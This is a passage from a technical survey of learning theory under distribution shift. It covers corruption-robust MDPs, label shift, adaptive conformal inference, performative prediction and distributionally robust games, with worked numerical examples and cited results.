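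*Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) summarises the known corruption bounds. When regret is measured on the clean model, the best rate in the number of episodes K is √K plus the amount of corruption in the losses and transitions. When it is measured on the corrupted model, the loss term disappears but the transition term remains. If Nature controls a single step in every episode, the transition term grows in proportion to K and the guarantee becomes useless.

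Schlisselberg and colleagues model problems such as a communication network with one vulnerable router. They let the transitions change arbitrarily at Λ fixed steps of each episode, while the other transitions follow an unknown but constant model. All losses may be adversarial.

Most methods for decision processes use the probability that a policy reaches each state. This probability now changes between episodes, even if the Player's policy stays the same. Schlisselberg and colleagues split it into two factors. The first is the probability of reaching the state given particular outcomes of the adversarial steps, and it is the same in every episode. The second is the probability that Nature's transitions produce those outcomes, and the algorithm treats this probability as part of the changing loss.

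With S states and A actions, the regret is of order

H · S^Λ · √(K · S · A^(Λ+1)) + H²S√(AK) + H³S²A,

up to logarithms. It is exponential in the number of adversarial steps but not in the length of the episode. For H = 10, S = 5, A = 2 and one adversarial step, and ignoring constants, the bound falls below the maximum possible loss after about 17,000 episodes. If all transitions were adversarial, the best possible rate would be √((SA)^H · K), which takes 100 million episodes to fall that far.

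The benchmark includes policies that remember the whole episode, which can outperform policies based only on the current state when Nature controls transitions. If the adversarial steps are consecutive and the benchmark contains only policies based on the current state, the main term falls to H√(K · S³ · A^(Λ+1)), so its dependence on the number of states is no longer exponential.

These bounds assume that the Player knows which steps are adversarial. If it doesn't, it can run one copy of the algorithm for every possible set of Λ steps and use EXP3 to choose among them. With ten steps, nine of which have transitions, the Player needs 9 copies for one adversarial step and 84 for three. Each copy learns only from episodes in which the Player uses it, so the Player must sometimes pick a copy at random. This exploration adds a term of order K^(2/3) to the bound, which Schlisselberg and colleagues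 believe is unlikely to be optimal.

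## From training data to a different deployment distribution

Corruption and drift affect the rounds of the game, so regret reflects them. But to bound a learned rule's loss after the game, the Player needs a link between the rounds it played and later data.

### Online-to-batch conversion

Suppose each round consists of a context and its correct label, and the rounds are independent draws from a distribution Q. Before round t, the Player holds a rule h_t that depends only on earlier rounds. After the game, the Player picks one of h_1, …, h_T uniformly at random and deploys it. This procedure is called online-to-batch conversion. Let L_Q(h) be the expected loss of h on a new draw from Q.

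1. The Player chose h_t before seeing round t, so the expected loss of h_t in that round, given the past, is L_Q(h_t).
2. The expected loss of the randomly chosen rule on new data is the average of these values, which equals the Player's expected average loss during the game.
3. The Player's total loss is R_T plus the loss of the best rule in hindsight. That rule loses no more than f*, the rule with the lowest expected loss under Q.

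Therefore

E L_Q(h) ≤ L_Q(f*) + E[R_T]/T.

In the first section's example with two rules, f has an expected loss of 0.26 under Q, and Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 59, so a randomly chosen past rule has an expected loss of at most 0.266. The guarantee does not cover the last rule h_T, because individual rules can be poor even when the average loss is low. If the loss is convex in the prediction, the Player can average the predictions of all T rules instead of picking one.

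### Replacing the distribution

Now let the deployment data follow P instead of Q, where both distributions describe contexts and labels together. The basic TV inequality applies to each h_t, so

E L_P(h) ≤ L_Q(f*) + E[R_T]/T + TV(P, Q).

Compared with the best rule under P, the TV counts twice. A longer game reduces only the regret term. If P makes nothing more than r times as likely as Q does, a multiplicative bound also holds:

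E L_P(h) ≤ r · (L_Q(f*) + E[R_T]/T).

The multiplicative bound is smaller than the additive bound if the loss under Q is below TV/(r − 1). In the example, the share of context A falls from 80% to 60%, so TV is 0.2, r is 2 and the limit is 0.2. The loss of f under Q is 0.26, which is above the limit, so the additive bound (0.46) is smaller than the multiplicative one (0.52). The true loss of f under P is 0.42.

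The multiplicative bound is much stronger when some rule fits all the labels. With independent contexts and a fixed true threshold, the Player in the first section makes at most about 20 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, so a rule picked at random from its past rounds has an expected error of at most 0.002 under Q. If r = 3 and the true threshold stays the same, the error under P is at most 0.006 and tends to zero as T grows. With a TV distance of 0.2, the additive bound never falls below 0.2.

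The additive argument also works if the distribution changed during the game. If the data in round t came from Q_t, the expected loss under P is at most the Player's expected average loss plus the average of TV(P, Q_t) over all rounds.

### A bound for classifiers

TV takes every event into account, including events that make no difference to the Player's rules. In 2010, Shai Ben-David and co-authors published a bound for yes/no rules that considers only the regions where two rules in the class F disagree. It uses two quantities:

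- D is the largest difference between P(f ≠ g) and Q(f ≠ g) over all pairs of rules f and g in F.
- λ is the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that a single rule in F can achieve.

For every rule h in F,

error under P ≤ error under Q + D + λ.

To prove the bound, let f° be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong, either f° is also wrong or the two disagree, so the error of h under P is at most the error of f° under P plus P(h ≠ f°). Replacing P(h ≠ f°) with Q(h ≠ f°) adds at most D. Two rules that disagree cannot both be right, so Q(h ≠ f°) is at most the sum of their errors under Q. The errors of f° under P and Q add up to λ.

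D never exceeds the TV between the two distributions of contexts and can be far smaller. For example, suppose Q is uniform on [0,1] and P is uniform on every second cell when the interval is divided into 1,000 equal cells. The TV is 0.5, but D is at most 0.001 if F consists of thresholds, because two thresholds disagree on an interval and the probabilities of any interval under P and Q differ by at most 0.001. If F has finite VC dimension, the Player can estimate D from unlabelled contexts, because the observed frequencies of all disagreement regions converge uniformly to their probabilities.

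A learner cannot determine λ from unlabelled contexts. Suppose contexts are uniform on [0,1] during both training and deployment, but the true threshold moves from 0.5 in training to 0.7 in deployment. Then D is 0 and λ is 0.2, which equals the error of the old threshold in deployment. If the threshold had stayed at 0.5, the unlabelled data would look the same, but λ would be 0.

λ can also make the bound worse than the one with TV. If P = Q and the best rule has an error of 0.3, λ is 0.6 although nothing has changed. A few labels from deployment are often more useful than either bound. With 100 labelled examples, the Player can estimate the error of h under P directly, with a standard error of at most 0.05.

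### Equilibria under changed contexts

In a game with several learners, training may produce an equilibrium instead of a single rule. *Contextual Games* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2021) studies games in which all players see a context before they move and receive rewards between 0 and 1. Its equilibrium concept involves a mediator, such as a navigation service that sees the traffic conditions and recommends a route to each driver. The mediator's policy maps each context to a distribution over joint actions. The policy is a contextual coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain, on average over the contexts, by ignoring all recommendations and following its own rule.

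The mediator can build such a policy from the record of play by copying, for each context that occurred, the frequencies of the joint actions the players chose in it. Sessa and colleagues show that the average gain from deviating is then at most the largest regret of any player, divided by T. For contexts that never occurred, the policy is arbitrary.

This guarantee covers only the observed contexts. If these are independent draws from Q, their frequencies converge to Q, and the policy converges to an equilibrium under Q. Sessa and colleagues also state a finite-time bound, but one of its terms does not shrink with T and exceeds 1 in any game with more than one combination of context and joint action. Since no player can gain more than 1, the bound is uninformative. The term arises because the proof covers every possible record of play, and the number of records grows exponentially with T.

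The following bound comes from a direct calculation, not a published source. The gain from deviating in a given context lies between −1 and 1, so replacing Q with P changes the average gain by at most 2·TV(P, Q). Therefore, if no player can gain more than ε by deviating under Q, no player can gain more than ε + 2·TV(P, Q) under P. The same argument applies to the step from observed frequencies to Q, which adds at most √(k/T) on average for k possible contexts and T rounds, or about 0.03 for 10 contexts and 10,000 rounds.

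A change in how often each context occurs can destroy an exact equilibrium. Suppose that in context A, following the mediator's recommendation is better by 0.2 than any fixed action, while in context B a player could gain 0.6 by deviating. A player who ignores the mediator must do so in both contexts. If A occurs in 80% of rounds, deviating loses 0.04 on average, so the policy is an equilibrium. If A occurs in only 60% of rounds, deviating gains 0.12 on average, and the policy is no longer an equilibrium.

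This offsetting cannot occur if the players randomise independently of each other, as in a Nash equilibrium. The best deviation in each context then gains at least zero, so the average gain under P is at most r times the gain under Q. An exact equilibrium under Q therefore remains one under any P that adds no new contexts.

Players can also get a guarantee for each context by running a separate copy of Hedge in each one. With five actions and full feedback, the average gain from deviating in a context that occurred n times is at most √((ln 5)/n). If context A occurred 9,900 times and context B 100 times, the bounds are 0.013 and 0.127, and their average weighted by frequency is 0.014. If both contexts are equally common at deployment, the average rises to 0.070, compared with 0.99 under the TV bound.

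Sessa and colleagues handle contexts that never occurred by assuming that similar contexts and actions lead to similar rewards. When a context arrives, one of their algorithms estimates what each action would have earned in it against the opponents' past moves, then runs Hedge on these estimates. This requires the opponents not to react to the current context. The part of the regret bound that comes from Hedge then holds in every context, including new ones, but the reward estimates may be poor in contexts unlike any the Player has seen.

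*Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (Xiang, Wang and Cai, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games, such as price competition between hotels, in which expected payoffs are linear in the features of the context. Both players aim for the Nash equilibrium of the current context's payoff matrix, so a change in the mix of contexts leaves the equilibrium strategies the same, but it does change the value of the game, which is an average over contexts. If the value is 0.2 in context A and 0.7 in context B, the average rises from 0.30 to 0.40 when the share of A falls from 80% to 60%. The paper's estimate of the average has an error of order 1/√T after T rounds, but it is an estimate for the old mix of contexts.

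### Adapting without labels

A Player who keeps learning after deployment can correct some errors that no bound could rule out in advance. In online label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the distribution of contexts within each label does not. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sensors that monitor wild animals. The mix of species varies with place and season, and nobody labels the incoming data in time.

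Suppose a model classifies 90% of deer and 20% of boar as deer on labelled training data. If it classifies 55% of deer and boar images as deer in deployment, the true share s of deer solves 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.55, so s = 0.5. With more species, the Player collects these rates in a confusion matrix C and multiplies the predicted frequencies by the inverse of C to estimate the true shares.

Bai and colleagues use the estimated shares to reweight the losses on the training data, which gives an unbiased estimate of the current expected loss. Single images give extreme estimates of the shares. For example, one report of deer becomes 114% deer and −14% boar. The negative weight can make the estimated loss non-convex, but its expected value stays convex if the original loss is convex, which is enough for gradient descent to work.

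The best step size depends on how quickly the label shares change, which the Player doesn't know. The algorithm therefore runs copies of gradient descent with different step sizes (nine copies for 10,000 rounds) and combines them with Hedge. Its dynamic regret is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), where V is the total variation of the label shares over time and T is the number of rounds. For V = 1 and T = 10,000, this is 0.046 per round, ignoring constant factors.

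In simulations with 100 unlabelled examples per round, Bai and colleagues' algorithm had an error of 4.27% when the class shares switched back and forth abruptly, compared with 7.87% for a model that was not updated. When the shares changed slowly and linearly, the algorithm's error was 5.44%, higher than the 4.70% of a simpler method from *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021).

In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) correct the model's output without changing the model. They multiply the probability it gives each label by the ratio of the label's current share to its training share, then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If deer and boar were equally common in training but 90% of animals are now deer, a 30% probability of deer becomes 79%. This method also works for decision trees and neural networks because it does not require a loss that is convex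 in the model's parameters.

The Player's remaining task is to track the shares, which the algorithm does with averages whose length it adjusts to the observed changes. The dynamic regret is of order

K^(1/6) · V^(1/3)T^(2/3) / σ^(2/3) + √(KT)/σ,

up to logarithms, where K is the number of labels and σ is the smallest singular value of C. σ is close to zero if the model can hardly tell some of the labels apart. If σ falls to an eighth of its value, the first term grows by a factor of 4 and the second by a factor of 8.

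Both methods divide by quantities from the training data, so errors in those data persist. With N labelled training examples, the error in C is of order 1/√N, and unlabelled data do not reduce it. Over T rounds, this error can add up to order T/√N. Baby and colleagues therefore restrict their analysis to games with T of order √N, or about 1,000 rounds for a million examples, ignoring constants.

Misspecification is harder to notice. Suppose deer grow a winter coat, and the model recognises only 70% of them. If half of the animals are deer, it reports deer in 45% of images, and the Player infers a share of 36%. Every reported frequency between 20% and 90% is compatible with some share of deer, so the Player can't detect the error from the reports alone. The full distribution of the model's scores might reveal it, if no mixture of the two training classes could produce that distribution.

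### Adaptive conformal inference

If the correct labels arrive after each round, the Player can control how often its predictions fail without assuming anything about the data. Conformal inference turns a forecast into a set of plausible values. The Player computes a score for each past round, such as the distance between forecast and outcome, and finds the threshold that a fraction 1 − α of the scores do not exceed. The next prediction set contains all values whose score is at most this threshold. For example, if 90% of past temperature forecasts were within 3 degrees, a forecast of 20 becomes the interval from 17 to 23. When the order of the data carries no information, the set contains the outcome with probability about 1 − α.

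Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed α with a value α_t that the Player updates after every round:

α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and a step size η of 0.005, each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and so tends to enlarge the next set. Each hit raises α_t by 0.0005.

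The coverage bound has a short proof:

1. If α_t is below 0, the set contains every possible value. The Player cannot miss, so α_t rises.
2. If α_t is above 1, the set is empty. The Player must miss, so α_t falls.
3. A single step changes α_t by less than η, so α_t always stays between −η and 1 + η.
4. Adding up the updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + η(αT − number of misses). Since α_{T+1} is bounded, the number of misses must stay close to αT.

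For every sequence of data, therefore,

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + η) / (ηT).

With the values above and α_1 = 0.1, the right side is 181/T, or 0.018 after 10,000 rounds. Because α_t is bounded, a similar limit of (1 + 2η)/(ηn) holds for every stretch of n consecutive rounds. This equals 202/n, so the limit is weak for stretches of a few hundred rounds.

The guarantee can hold even when the sets are useless. Suppose each outcome is further from the forecast than all previous ones, so that every finite set misses. After 23 misses, α_t is below zero. From then on, the Player predicts the set of all possible outcomes in about nine rounds out of ten and misses in the other, which gives the guaranteed 90% coverage.

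Average coverage can also be high when coverage in one context is poor. If context A makes up 80% of rounds and its sets never miss, the sets for context B, which makes up the other 20%, can miss half the time and average coverage will still be 90%. A Player who wants coverage in both contexts could run a separate update for each, but coverage in rare contexts would then take longer to reach its target.

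For coverage in a single round, Gibbs and Candès have to model the change. They assume that the data depend on a hidden state that follows a Markov chain, and that the algorithm has been running long enough to settle. Let α* be the setting that would give the right coverage in the current state, and let v be its average change per round. If the true miss rate changes by at most as much as α_t does, the mean squared gap between the miss rate and α is at most

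v(1 + η)/η + η/2.

A larger step size follows changes faster but makes α_t less steady. With η = 0.005, the bound allows a typical gap of 5 percentage points even when nothing changes. With the same η and v = 0.0001, it allows 15 points. The best step size for that v, √(2v) ≈ 0.014, lowers the bound to 12 points.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, ordered by time zone. With a fixed α, coverage fell well below 90% at the time-zone changes and, for Fannie Mae stock, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed near 90% in both cases. Coverage swung much more widely when they used a score that did not divide the volatility errors by the predicted volatility.

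### Predictions that change the data

Sometimes the deployed model causes the shift. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this with a map from each model parameter θ to the distribution D(θ) of the data that result from deploying it. The common response is repeated retraining, where θ_{t+1} minimises the expected loss under D(θ_t). A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

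Retraining converges to a unique stable point under three conditions on the map and the loss, provided that ε < γ/β:

- If θ changes by δ, the distribution moves by at most εδ in earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or in θ.
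- The loss is strongly convex, so that its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ.

If θ changes by δ, the data move by at most εδ, so the slope of the expected loss changes by at most βεδ. The slope is zero at the minimum and rises by at least γ per unit of θ, so the minimum moves by at most (εβ/γ)δ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each retraining brings the model closer to the stable point.

For a one-dimensional example of divergence, suppose a navigation app forecasts that θ thousand cars will use a road, and drivers avoid roads with high forecasts. The actual number is y = 10 − 1.5θ, and the loss is (y − θ)²/2. Here β = γ = 1, so the condition is ε < 1, which fails because ε = 1.5. The stable forecast is 4. If the app starts at 5 and always uses the last count as its next forecast, its forecasts are 5, 2.5, 6.25, 0.6 and 9.1, and the distance from 4 grows by half each time. Since the number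 of cars can't be negative, the forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 10. If drivers reacted only a third as strongly, with y = 10 − 0.5θ, the forecasts would converge to 6.67.

If the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can fail to converge even when the data react only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome is y = εθ. Each retraining moves θ to the end of the interval opposite its current sign, so θ jumps between −1 and 1 however small ε is. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the condition ε < γ/β and notes that retraining has no convergence guarantee if any of the three assumptions fails.

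Retraining may still converge if the Player changes the procedure. If the navigation app averages each new count with its previous forecast, it predicts 5, 3.75, 4.06 and 3.98, and settles at 4. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves a general benefit from using earlier models as well as the latest one. With two models, the contraction factor in its bound falls by about 13%, so the guarantee covers somewhat stronger reactions. But the bound shrinks by the contraction factor only every second round, so convergence is not necessarily faster.

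Finite samples add estimation error. The guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues then requires ε < γ/(2β). To ensure a result within δ of the stable point, it also requires on the order of 1/(εδ)^m samples per round, where m is the dimension of the data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 400 samples in two dimensions and about 10 trillion in ten for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops methods for statistical inference about the stable point during repeated retraining, including ways to combine a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones.

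A stable point may be a poor choice even when it is known exactly. Perdomo and colleagues show that it lies within 2Lε/γ of the model with the lowest loss on the data that model causes, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the stable point can be the worst possible model, even when ε < γ/β and retraining converges.

For instance, a shop chooses a stock level θ between 0 and 1, which costs θ²/2. It earns zθ, where demand z = 0.8θ grows with the stock on display. If the shop retrains each round by treating the last observed z as fixed, it sets θ = z, so its stock shrinks from 1 to 0.8, then 0.64, and toward 0, where profit is zero. If it always kept its stock at 1, it would earn a profit of 0.3 per round. At θ = 0 the shop has no ordinary regret, because with no demand, no amount of stock would have made a profit. But its policy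 regret, which accounts for how demand would have responded to more stock, is 0.3 per round.

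## Playing against a set of possible distributions

A Player who cannot correct an assumed distribution after deployment can prepare for errors in it beforehand. Instead of a single distribution, the Player specifies an ambiguity set 𝒫 of distributions it considers possible and picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation, and Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey it. It amounts to a game with three moves:

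1. The Player picks an action x.
2. Nature picks the distribution P in 𝒫 that makes the expected loss of x as large as possible.
3. Chance draws the context from P.

The Player therefore solves

min over x, max over P in 𝒫 of E_P ℓ(x).

Let V be this minimum. If the Player repeats the action that attains it, the expected loss in each round is at most V as long as that round's distribution belongs to 𝒫. This holds even if Nature picks a different member of 𝒫 each round in response to everything that has happened. Unlike a regret bound, V limits the loss itself, and the Player needs no feedback.

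### A safe action and a tuned action

Suppose the Player has two actions. The safe action always loses 0.4, while the tuned action loses 0.1 in context A and 0.9 in context B. The Player assumes that B has probability 0.2, so it expects the tuned action to lose 0.26.

Now let 𝒫 contain every distribution within total variation distance r of the assumed one. Nature can raise the probability of B to 0.2 + r, so the worst-case loss of the tuned action is 0.26 + 0.8r. This exceeds 0.4 when r > 0.175.

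| Radius r | Worst-case loss of the tuned action | Robust choice | Actual loss if B has probability 0.2 | Actual loss if B has probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | tuned | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | tuned | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.42 | safe | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | safe | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A radius of 0.1 makes the Player's forecast more cautious but does not change its action, so it gives no protection. With a radius of 0.2, the Player takes the safe action, whose loss does not depend on the context. This protects the Player even if B has probability 0.5, a distribution that lies outside the set at distance 0.3.

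With more than two contexts, Nature moves probability r from the contexts where the action loses least to the one where it loses most. That context may have probability zero under the assumed distribution.

### When the truth lies outside the set

Let Q be the assumed distribution, and suppose the true distribution P is at distance r + e from it, so that it misses the set by e. Let w be the range of the chosen action's loss, that is, its highest loss minus its lowest. The expected loss under P is then at most V + e·w. The proof takes three steps:

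1. Let P′ be the mixture of Q and P that gives P the weight r/(r + e). Its distance from Q is r, so it belongs to the ambiguity set, and its distance from P is e.
2. Since P′ is in the set, the expected loss under P′ is at most V.
3. By the basic TV inequality from the first section, rescaled from losses between 0 and 1 to losses with range w, moving from P′ to P adds at most e·w.

With a radius of 0.1, for example, the Player chooses the tuned action and V is 0.34. If B has probability 0.5, then e is 0.2 and w is 0.8. The bound is 0.34 + 0.16 = 0.50, which equals the tuned action's loss.

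A distribution just outside the set therefore does little harm. In a repeated game, the average of e over the rounds replaces e in the bound. If B has probability 0.5 in a quarter of the rounds and at most 0.3 in the others, the average loss is at most 0.38. But the bound does not show whether another action would have been better. For example, when B has probability 0.5, the safe action would have lost 0.1 less.

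### Which shifts a set admits

The radius can also be measured with other notions of distance. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) set contains every P with D(P‖Q) ≤ r, and a Wasserstein set contains every P within earth mover's distance r of Q. The table gives the smallest radius at which each kind of set includes a given shift. In the Wasserstein column, d is the distance between the contexts that lose probability and those that gain it.

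| Shift | TV | KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| B rises from 20% to 37.5%, where the robust choice changes | 0.175 | 0.081 | 0.175d |
| B rises from 20% to 50% | 0.3 | 0.223 | 0.3d |
| A common context rises from 50% to 51% | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01d |
| A rare context rises from 0.1% to 1.1% | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.01d |
| A context with probability zero rises to 1% | 0.01 | no radius | 0.01d |
| Every reading moves up by s, to values not seen before | 1 | no radius | s |

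A KL set suits a Player who has listed the right contexts but may have their frequencies wrong. Raising a context's probability by one percentage point requires about 80 times the radius if the context is rare rather than common. Nature maximises the Player's expected loss within a KL set by multiplying each Q(x) by e^(ℓ(x)/λ) and rescaling, with λ chosen so that the divergence from Q equals the radius. These are Hedge's weights with the sign of the exponent reversed, so they favour contexts with high losses.

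A KL set of any radius doesn't protect against new contexts, because every distribution in it gives them zero probability. Swapping P and Q in the divergence gives what Kuhn and colleagues call a likelihood ambiguity set, which includes distributions with new contexts. Its radius must be at least about 0.01 to include a distribution that gives a new context 1% of the probability.

Total variation (TV) distance suits a Player who fears that a small share of rounds could contain arbitrary data. Kuhn and colleagues relate it to Peter Huber's model from robust statistics, in which a fixed fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution. But if a sensor starts to read 0.1 degrees too high, every reading may be a value that the original distribution never produces, so the TV distance can be 1 even though the contexts have hardly changed.

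A Wasserstein set handles the faulty sensor better. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, the worst-case loss is at most E_Q ℓ + rL, and a distribution that lies a distance e outside the set adds at most eL. These bounds don't hold for a loss that jumps. With a threshold rule, for example, Nature can push contexts near the threshold across it by moving them a very small distance.

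### Choosing the radius

If the only concern is sampling error, the Player can calculate a radius from the amount of data. For k contexts and n independent observations, the true distribution lies within

½√(k/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

of the observed frequencies in TV, with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term bounds the average error, and the second allows for bad luck. For two contexts and δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.193 after 100 observations and 0.061 after 1,000. If B makes up 20% of the observations, the Player uses the safe action until it has about 122 observations and the tuned action after that.

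This set is more conservative than the decision requires, because it has to be right about every event, while the Player only needs an upper limit on the loss of one action. Kuhn and colleagues report that a likelihood set with a radius proportional to 1/n gives the least conservative such limit when n is large. With the usual constant for 95% confidence, the radius is 1.92/n. In the example, the radius is small enough for the tuned action after 27 observations, although the approximation is rough with so little data.

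Both radii shrink to zero as data accumulate, so they give no lasting protection against a distribution that changes at deployment. After 1,000 observations, every distribution in the TV set gives B a probability of at most about 0.26. To cover a shift to 0.5, the Player needs other evidence, such as how much the share of B has varied across earlier years or locations.

If the radius is too large, the Player gives up good actions. With a radius of 0.2, it plays safe and, if its assumption is correct, loses 0.14 more per round than necessary, or 1,400 over 10,000 rounds. In general, if Q is correct, the robust action loses at most r·w more than the best action for Q, where w is now the range of that best action's loss. In the example, this limit is 0.16.

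Kuhn and colleagues cite a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal on investors who use a Wasserstein set for their assets' returns. As the set's radius grows without limit, the best strategy is to put the same amount into every asset, whatever the past returns were.

The Player's choice of action depends on the criterion as well as the radius. A Player who must choose one of the two actions could minimise the largest possible regret instead of the largest possible loss. At a radius of 0.2, B has a probability between 0 and 0.4. The tuned action can then lose at most 0.02 more than the safe one, while the safe action can lose up to 0.3 more than the tuned one. A Player minimising the largest regret would keep the tuned action until the radius reached 0.55.

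### Games with uncertain payoffs

When several players face the same uncertainty, each player's caution affects the others. John Harsanyi's standard model of such games gives the players a prior over the possible payoffs. *Robust game theory* (Aghassi and Bertsimas, 2006) replaces the prior with a set of possible payoffs. In a robust-optimisation equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises their worst-case payoff over that set, given the others' strategies.

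For example, suppose two players each choose between the safe and the tuned action, and choosing the tuned action adds 0.1 to each player's loss if both do it. If B is certain to have probability 0.2, both choose the tuned action and lose 0.36 each. With a TV radius of 0.1, the worst-case loss of the tuned action is 0.34 if only one player chooses it and 0.44 each if both do. In equilibrium, one player can therefore choose the tuned action while the other plays safe. Above a radius of 0.175, both play safe.

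An older solution for games without a prior is the ex post equilibrium, in which every strategy remains a best response whatever the true payoffs are. The example has no such equilibrium at a radius of 0.1. The player who plays safe would do better to switch if B's probability is 0.2, but not if it is 0.3. Aghassi and Bertsimas prove that robust-optimisation equilibria include all ex post equilibria and always exist in finite games with a bounded set of payoffs.

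*Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) covers players who have partial information about the payoff distribution, which is closer to the example. *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control* extends robust games to several rounds, with a state that the players' actions change, and proves that equilibria still exist.

### Robust decision processes and Markov games

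When actions affect later states, Nature can choose a distribution from an ambiguity set at every step. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024) treats this problem as a dynamic game between a controller and Nature.

If Nature moves after seeing the Player's action, the Player gains nothing by randomising. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) shows that, under certain conditions, both sides have optimal strategies that don't involve randomising, whereas ordinary zero-sum games usually require it. Under further convexity assumptions, the order of minimum and maximum does not matter.

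A small radius at each step can add up to a large one over many steps. If Nature can divert the process with probability 0.05 at every step, it can do so at least once in 20 steps with probability 0.64. A Player who expects one constant error in its transition model may therefore prepare for far more damage than that error could cause.

In a distributionally robust Markov game, several players move through the states together, and each has its own ambiguity set around a nominal transition model. The players have to estimate the nominal model from samples, and the number of samples they need can grow very quickly with the number of players, a problem known as the curse of multiagency. For example, ten players with ten actions each have 10 billion joint actions, so they can't try every combination.

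The curse is worse for some types of equilibrium than for others. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) notes that learning a Nash equilibrium can require exponentially many samples even in ordinary Markov games. A coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by ignoring the mediator, is easier to learn. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a method for ordinary Markov games that needs on the order of H¹¹S³A/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Here H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the largest number of actions available to any one player, and ε the accuracy. Earlier analyses of robust games, however, either depended on the number of joint actions or allowed very little uncertainty.

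Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removes this dependence for TV sets. The players use a simulator that draws the next state from the nominal model. With high probability, they find a policy from which no player can improve its worst-case result by more than ε, using a number of samples of order

S · A · H⁵ · D⁴ / ε⁴, where D is the largest value of min(H, 1/ρ) among the players

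and ρ is a player's TV radius. Each batch of simulated moves serves as bandit feedback for all players at once, so each one only has to learn about its own actions.

A larger radius ρ reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose losses per step lie between 0 and 1, and let G be the largest difference in worst-case future loss between any two states. Nature can move a player from any state, even the best, to the worst next state with probability ρ. Each additional step therefore makes G at most 1 + (1 − ρ)G, so G never exceeds 1/ρ. A larger ρ lowers this bound, and errors in the transition model matter less when the states differ less in future loss.

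For 20 states, ten steps, ten actions per player and ε = 1, the bound is about 200 billion samples at a radius of 0.1 and 320 million at 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the policy for the larger radius solves a more pessimistic game, so the smaller sample bound is no reason to choose that radius.

Games with many states need a further assumption about how the states resemble each other, and *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* uses linear functions of known features. It criticises an earlier approach for also requiring the lowest possible value to be zero, and for still suffering from the curse of multiagency in games without such features.

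### Hypotheses that are sets

The robust methods described so far rely on a known radius and a known or simulated centre. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets the Player learn during play which ambiguity set is correct. One of the paper's examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe how objects move, but people's behaviour is harder to predict and may depend on what the robot did earlier.

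The Player has a class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis M assigns a convex set M(a) of distributions over outcomes to every action a. In each round, the Player chooses an action, Nature picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis assigns to that action, and the Player sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. Nature can change its choice from round to round and base it on the whole history.

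Regret has a different meaning here. Appel and Kosoy use rewards, but in terms of losses, the regret under a hypothesis M is the Player's expected total loss minus

T · min over a, max over μ in M(a) of E_μ ℓ(a).

The Player thus competes with someone who knows M but not Nature's choices, and who always plays the action with the best guarantee.

In the example with two actions, suppose one hypothesis puts the probability of B between 0.1 and 0.3, and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.6. The benchmark is the tuned action's worst-case loss of 0.34 under the first hypothesis and the safe action's loss of 0.40 under the second. Suppose the class also contains a hypothesis with a range from 0.1 to 0.15, and the probability of B stays in that range. Then this hypothesis and the first are both true, and low regret under both means an average loss of about 0.22 or less. The Player therefore benefits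 when Nature is less hostile than the wider hypothesis allows.

The class must still contain a true hypothesis, one whose sets include Nature's distribution in every round. If B always has probability 0.35, none of these hypotheses is true and the theorem guarantees nothing. The Player could add a hypothesis that allows every distribution, which is always true. But this weaker assumption gives a weaker benchmark, the loss that the Player could guarantee against any Nature, which is 0.40 here.

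#### The main bound

The algorithm of Appel and Kosoy forecasts the distribution of outcomes for each action, then chooses a mixed action that either does well or helps to tell the hypotheses apart. Their Theorem 1 bounds the regret by

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

- β limits the total squared distance between the forecasts and the nearest distributions that the true hypothesis allows. The theorem uses the Hellinger distance, whose square is half the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))².
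- α limits how far the forecasts overestimate the total reward.
- δ is the probability that the limits α and β fail.
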